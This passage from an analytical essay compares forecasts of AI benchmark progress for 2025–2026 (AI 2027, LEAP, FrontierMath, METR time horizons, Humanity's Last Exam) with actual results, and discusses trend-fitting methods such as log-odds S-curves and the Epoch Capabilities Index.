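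The best-known forecast that proved too high is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on their numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as they had forecast. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they revised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

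Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by grouping their predictions into categories before averaging. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, they got 75%, with a median of 84%. The predictions cover company revenue, computing power and other things as well as benchmarks. The scenario described the course of events that its writers thought most likely. For a quantity with a long tail of slower outcomes, the most likely outcome can come well before the median, so progress that falls behind the scenario is weaker evidence of overestimation than progress that falls behind a median forecast would be.

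### The expert panel's forecasts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists, so their forecasts represent informed opinion much better than those in the AI Digest survey. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey of several questions.

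In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive-programming problems that its makers keep refreshing so that models cannot have seen them in training. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey.

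A reader replied that the 33% was five problems out of 15. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, which looks like a much smaller advance than a jump from 7% to 33%. The reader is right that the score is noisy. With five successes in 15 attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 58%. But the panel was asked to forecast the best score of any model, so lucky runs count, and a forecaster who knew how small the test was should have allowed for one. The 14% forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two problems.

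Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, gives a higher score for the same test in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He puts it at 53% by the end of 2025. Solving eight problems out of 15 would give that score, so it may be a later result or one on a different quarter's problems. But *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, also reports a best score of 53% on the medium problems and 0% on the hard ones, so Todd's figure may be for the medium problems instead of the hard ones. The 33% is safer to use because the institute that asked the question reported it and named the model and problem set. Both figures are far above what the panel expected for 2026.

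### FrontierMath and its corrected version

The panel's FrontierMath forecasts covered Tiers 1 to 3, but not the harder Tier 4 that Epoch AI added later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. The record was 19% when the institute wrote the question. Todd reports a score of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so the score passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

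These two scores probably come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones. That leaves 172 of the original 300 problems, or 57%, unchanged. A system that solved nearly every problem would have lost marks wherever the old answer key was wrong, so a score of 94% makes sense only on the corrected version. The 40.7% at the end of 2025 was on the old version, which the panel also used for its forecasts.

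If every faulty problem had counted against the models, the 40.7% would have come entirely from the sound 57% of the test, and the same system would have solved about 71% of the sound problems. On this extreme assumption, the correction accounts for about 30 of the 53 points between the two scores. The true effect is probably smaller, because not every error changes which answers count as correct.

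Even with the correction, the experts' forecast underestimated what AI could do. If the faulty problems did hold scores down, systems at the end of 2025 were already better at this kind of mathematics than 40.7% suggests, and the forecast of 75% by 2030 was even more cautious. However, "four years early" is an imprecise measure of the error, because 75% may have been very hard to reach while the test still contained the faulty problems.

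The results on Tier 4 make Todd's 94% easy to believe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 98%, or all but one of the problems. In spring 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and their median was between 60% and 70%. This test too changed after the forecasts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 12 corrections and seven removals among 50 problems. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to put more trust in scores from other companies' models or on the problems OpenAI has not seen.

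Forecasters who looked at the record at the end of 2025 came closer. In January 2026 Cotra expected about 80% on Tiers 1 to 3 by the end of the year, which was still at least 14 points too low but far better than the panel's forecast from the previous summer. Todd, whose forecasts were also mostly too low, says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

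### Time horizons

METR also uses a measure with no 100% ceiling, called the 50% time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to complete each of a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon will usually complete shorter tasks and fail longer ones.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a higher figure because recent doublings seemed faster.

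Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew the forecast. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours on similar tasks, if anyone could still measure it. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few hard tasks left that the model hadn't solved. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

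In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for the last six weeks of the year, the longest horizon would be about 35 hours at the end of 2026. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Cotra's January forecast was good and the March revision was far too high.

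The change of tasks makes that conclusion uncertain. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes would have grown to about 49 hours in a year, not 27. One likely reason for the gap is that the same model gets a shorter horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones. Cotra had warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that adding them would change the mix of tasks. The March guess was about tasks like the old ones, and no measurement on those can now confirm or refute it. Still, the November figure does not support a horizon above 100 hours.

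The doubling time of METR's time horizon was easier to forecast. Traders' median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was between 3.5 and 4 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose scenario had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, found early in 2026 that AI coding was advancing faster than they expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

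LEAP's panel was again too cautious. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Todd had forecast six hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened by early May.

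Forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress more in some fields than in others. In an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed ten forecasts about particular tasks and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecasts, while video and practical organisation were roughly on schedule. No AI system had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which she thought also made them easier for AI.

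### Humanity's Last Exam

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress does not fit every test. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions, some with images, in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed it because tests such as MMLU had become saturated. In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%.

Forecasters expected scores on Humanity's Last Exam to rise quickly. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) was 64.6% for the end of the year, with an interquartile range of 50.6% to 75.1%. Only 14 people had forecast by then. As more joined, the median fell to 55.4% and then to 50.1%. Traders on Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* (2025) expected 53.8% that spring.

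The top score on the Center for AI Safety's own list was 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). By that measure, the first Metaculus median was at least 26 points too high, and the score was also just below the middle range of the later, lower forecast, which was 39% to 61.1%. The size of the error depends on which scores count, because a model may do considerably better when it can search the web or run code.

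In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. This is above all of these medians for the end of 2025, though it is not directly comparable with the 38.3%. The forecasters expected roughly the right kind of rise, but up to a year too early.

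## Predicting scores from computing power and past trends

Forecasters can also fit a curve to past scores and extend it, which removes most of the judgement. A straight line would eventually leave the possible range of 0% to 100%, so researchers usually fit an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flat near both limits.

### The S-curve

The calculation starts from the log-odds of a score. If p is the share of problems a model solves, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. They are 0 at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. They have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can run through them indefinitely:

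log-odds of the score = a + b × log(training compute)

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The constant a sets the level of the line, and b is how much the log-odds x rises each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Converting x back into a percentage with p = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the line into an S-shaped curve.

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds, and a model starts at −6, a score of 0.2%. Five tenfold increases then take the score to 1.8%, 11.9%, 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%. The first increase adds less than two points, while the third and fourth add 38 points each. A score can therefore seem stuck near zero and then rise fast, even though the log-odds rise steadily throughout.

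The curve is also hardest to fit in the flat part at the bottom. On a test of 500 problems, 0.2% is one correct answer, which may be luck, so early scores are little help in estimating a and b. A standard reference for this approach is *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), by David Owen of Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite Owen on the particular difficulty of forecasting before scores reach the steep part. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that Owen fitted curves to models from different developers, even though some developers get more out of the same compute than others.

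### The MATH forecast in log-odds

In percentage points, the MATH score rose seven and a half times as much in the contest's first year as the crowd expected. On the log-odds scale, it rose about four times as much as expected. The starting score of 6.9% is −2.60, the forecast of 12.7% is −1.93 and the result of 50.3% is 0.01, so the expected rise was 0.67 and the actual rise was 2.61. The ratio is smaller on this scale because a given step in log-odds corresponds to more percentage points near the middle of the range.

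The S-shape does not explain the remaining factor of four, which arose because the forecasters expected much too slow a rise. They had already allowed for the S-shape. Their medians for 2022 to 2025 rise by 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88 in log-odds, which is roughly a straight line, and a straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in scores.

A better curve through the 2021 data would not have helped much either. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a score of 40% would take 10³⁵ parameters by extending a trend in percentage points. An S-curve can be fitted instead by extending the trend in log-odds. Their fifteenfold increase in model size raised the score by 0.26 in log-odds, and reaching 40% takes another 2.2. That requires between eight and nine more fifteenfold increases, or about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is still some 20 million times the size of Minerva, the model that passed 40% in 2022.

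A forecast that used the correct long-run slope would still have had a large error. The record score rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 94.8% at the start of 2025, and a straight line in log-odds between those two points passes through about 33% in June 2022. Minerva scored well above that line, and progress over the following year was slower than the average for the whole period.

### Whether single tasks are predictable

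A benchmark such as MLU averages scores over many tasks, and scores on individual tasks might improve less regularly than the average. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with published results for Gopher, a DeepMind language model that came in several sizes. For each task, the post compared the gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters with the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion. The correlation was about zero, and using log-odds made no difference. In PaLM's results, the gain from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters explained about 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 billion to 540 billion.

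This was odd, because under both obvious theories one gain should help predict the next. If some tasks are easier for models to learn, large gains should tend to follow large gains. If the scores are mostly noise, small gains should tend to follow large ones, because a lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. The post's author wondered whether task scores behave like a stock index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict its next move.

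Critics replied that noise was hiding the pattern. Many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions, so a model with a true score of 50% will often score five points higher or lower by chance. They also objected that comparing one pair of models gives only a single observation, however many tasks it covers. The author answered that noise should produce a negative correlation, not a zero one. But noise in the middle score lowers the covariance of the two measured gains by the variance of that noise. A result near zero therefore suggests, as one reader argued, that the noise roughly cancelled a real positive relationship.

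The author thought it unlikely that the two would cancel in every dataset. Another reader offered an explanation that doesn't require them to cancel. If each task follows a steep S-curve, and the models differ in size by a factor of 40, many tasks will go through most of their rise between one model and the next. Few tasks will then show large gains twice in a row, even if every task follows its curve exactly. Testing models closer together in size would reveal the curves, but outsiders usually see only the models that companies release, so they can't reliably predict the next gain on a single task from the last one.

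### Pooling many models

Averaging over many models and tasks removes much of this noise. Ruan and colleagues used about 100 publicly available models. Their main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's models of different sizes. They applied principal component analysis to scores on standard benchmarks. This method finds the weighted averages of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One such average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%.

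Within each family, this general measure of ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore fit the log-odds of a score on a harder task directly to the ability measures instead of to compute. They report that they could precisely predict GPT-4's performance on tasks where it acts as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also registered their fitted curves so that others could check them against later models.

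That result is impressive, but it differs from the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest. It predicts a model's score on a hard test from its measured scores on easier ones, not when such a model will appear. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to account for timing. They compared six methods that predict the benchmark score from either training compute or release date, directly or through a general measure of ability. They used two such measures, the leading average from a principal component analysis and a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players.

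They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next group's scores. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
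|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the chat rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods start from the date, which makes sense because the date reflects both better algorithms and more compute. But few models were the best of their time, so the sample is small, and the differences between methods with similar accuracy may be due to chance.

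For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the date to predict a chat rating, then used the rating to predict a benchmark score. They chose chat ratings because nearly all leading models have one. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then fitted an S-curve relating ratings to benchmark scores, using all the models they had. To forecast scores for January 2026, they extended the line to that date and used the S-curve to convert the predicted rating into a score.

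*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified. One passage in its introduction gives 85%, but the abstract, the results section and the summary on the website of Apollo Research, the AI evaluator where several of the researchers worked, all give 87%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. On Cybench, the forecast was 66% and the result was 82%. The paper's simple formula did about as well on these two tests as the several hundred interested people in the AI Digest survey, whose median forecasts of 88% and 62% missed in the same directions by similar amounts.

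The SWE-bench forecast was too high, which is surprising because some of the researchers had expected the forecasts to be too low. They had fitted the curves almost entirely to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast may have been too high partly because the fitted curve levels off at 100%, while scores on a test with faulty problems level off lower. Scaling the same curve to a ceiling of 93% would lower the forecast to 81%, though refitting it to the earlier scores would undo part of that correction.

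For RE-Bench, the formula predicted a score of 0.73, far below the actual 1.13. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of each model. Its central date for reaching the human level of 1.0 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of almost eight years reflects how little data there was, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

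### One scale for many benchmarks

Any single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress before it saturates. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index joins many of them into one long series, and Ho and colleagues explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, the slope is large, meaning that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

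Benchmarks can be put on the same scale if some models have scores on more than one of them. Suppose one model has scores on an easy and a medium test, and another has scores on the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are, and their other scores then show how much the easy and hard tests differ in difficulty. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores. They set the zero point, which is arbitrary, at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses the same method with different units.

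The capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 a year, even though the calculation uses neither dates nor compute. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to bend once, the best fit put the bend around April 2024, with the rate of progress roughly doubling from 0.35 to 0.69 a year.

The bend alone is moderate evidence of an acceleration. The same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none, and the 1.95-fold increase in the real data fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set. METR's time horizons also seem to have grown faster from 2024, which supports the finding, though both measures test many of the same models.

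The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year, and every model that set a new record on the scale after that was a reasoning model. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist adds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this reading, the two companies adopted the same method at different times, and the two accelerations should not be counted as a general trend towards ever faster progress. This is plausible but not established, because the data for any single company are sparse.

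### What computing power leaves out

By a rough estimate on the same scale, a forecast from compute alone would miss more than half of the yearly rise of 0.55. Ho and colleagues assume that C = k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate from three families of Meta's Llama models that k is about 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and this part of the rise would have happened without any increase in compute. It also means that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

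The factor of six is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured part of it directly by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Their experiments were tiny by current standards and left out everything that companies do after the first stage of training, so the figure for leading models is probably higher.

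Much of the recent progress has come from training done after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and developers reward it for success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the two models are 0.74 apart, or about two years of progress at the pace before 2024. A forecast based on pretraining compute would have missed nearly all of that gap.

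Scores also depend on the software, instructions and computation used when a model answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues wrote. The best public system using the same model, and therefore the same training compute, solved 62.2%, with more computation per problem and instructions tailored to the test.

Pretraining was supposed to be the predictable part. Researchers measure it by the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. The usual scaling law is L = c/C^γ + h, where L is the loss, C is now compute and h is a floor on the loss. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by less each year.

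In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures that do not fit this pattern. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen part of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

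How much this should change forecasts depends on the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly due to OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once that research has been used. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be sure of it.

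A faster fall in loss does not translate directly into benchmark scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not show the break that appeared in OpenAI's loss. In December, METR researchers suggested the hypothesis, so far unconfirmed, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect test scores but not loss.

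### Benchmark trends and real work

A forecast can get a benchmark score right and still mislead people about what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters had calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the calculation gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. This implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks a computer can grade, when real work is messier.

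Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tasks. In METR's November report, public models reach at most 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and horizons at 80% are shorter, so the extrapolated 26.7 hours at 80% in September was probably too high. The formula Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into time horizons also magnifies small errors. An error of 0.2 in capability, about the spread among the ten best models of late 2025, doubles the horizon. But a gap remains without the extrapolation, because METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview at 80%, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

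The best reply is that the two figures measure different things. Time horizons vary with the kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given, such as those with a missing file or a request that makes no sense. If more than a fifth of real requests are like that, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms of the argument.

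This reply defends the benchmarks as measurements but concedes Naam's practical point, since employees have to deal with the messy requests too. It also means that Naam can be right without contradicting Todd, who had argued a month earlier that almost everyone underestimated AI. Todd mostly compared forecasts with the results they were meant to predict, and Naam grants that the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate". A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would do little harm, because forecasters could correct for it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap widened between June and October 2026, as OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. So far, the evidence for that claim is a few months of data from one company.
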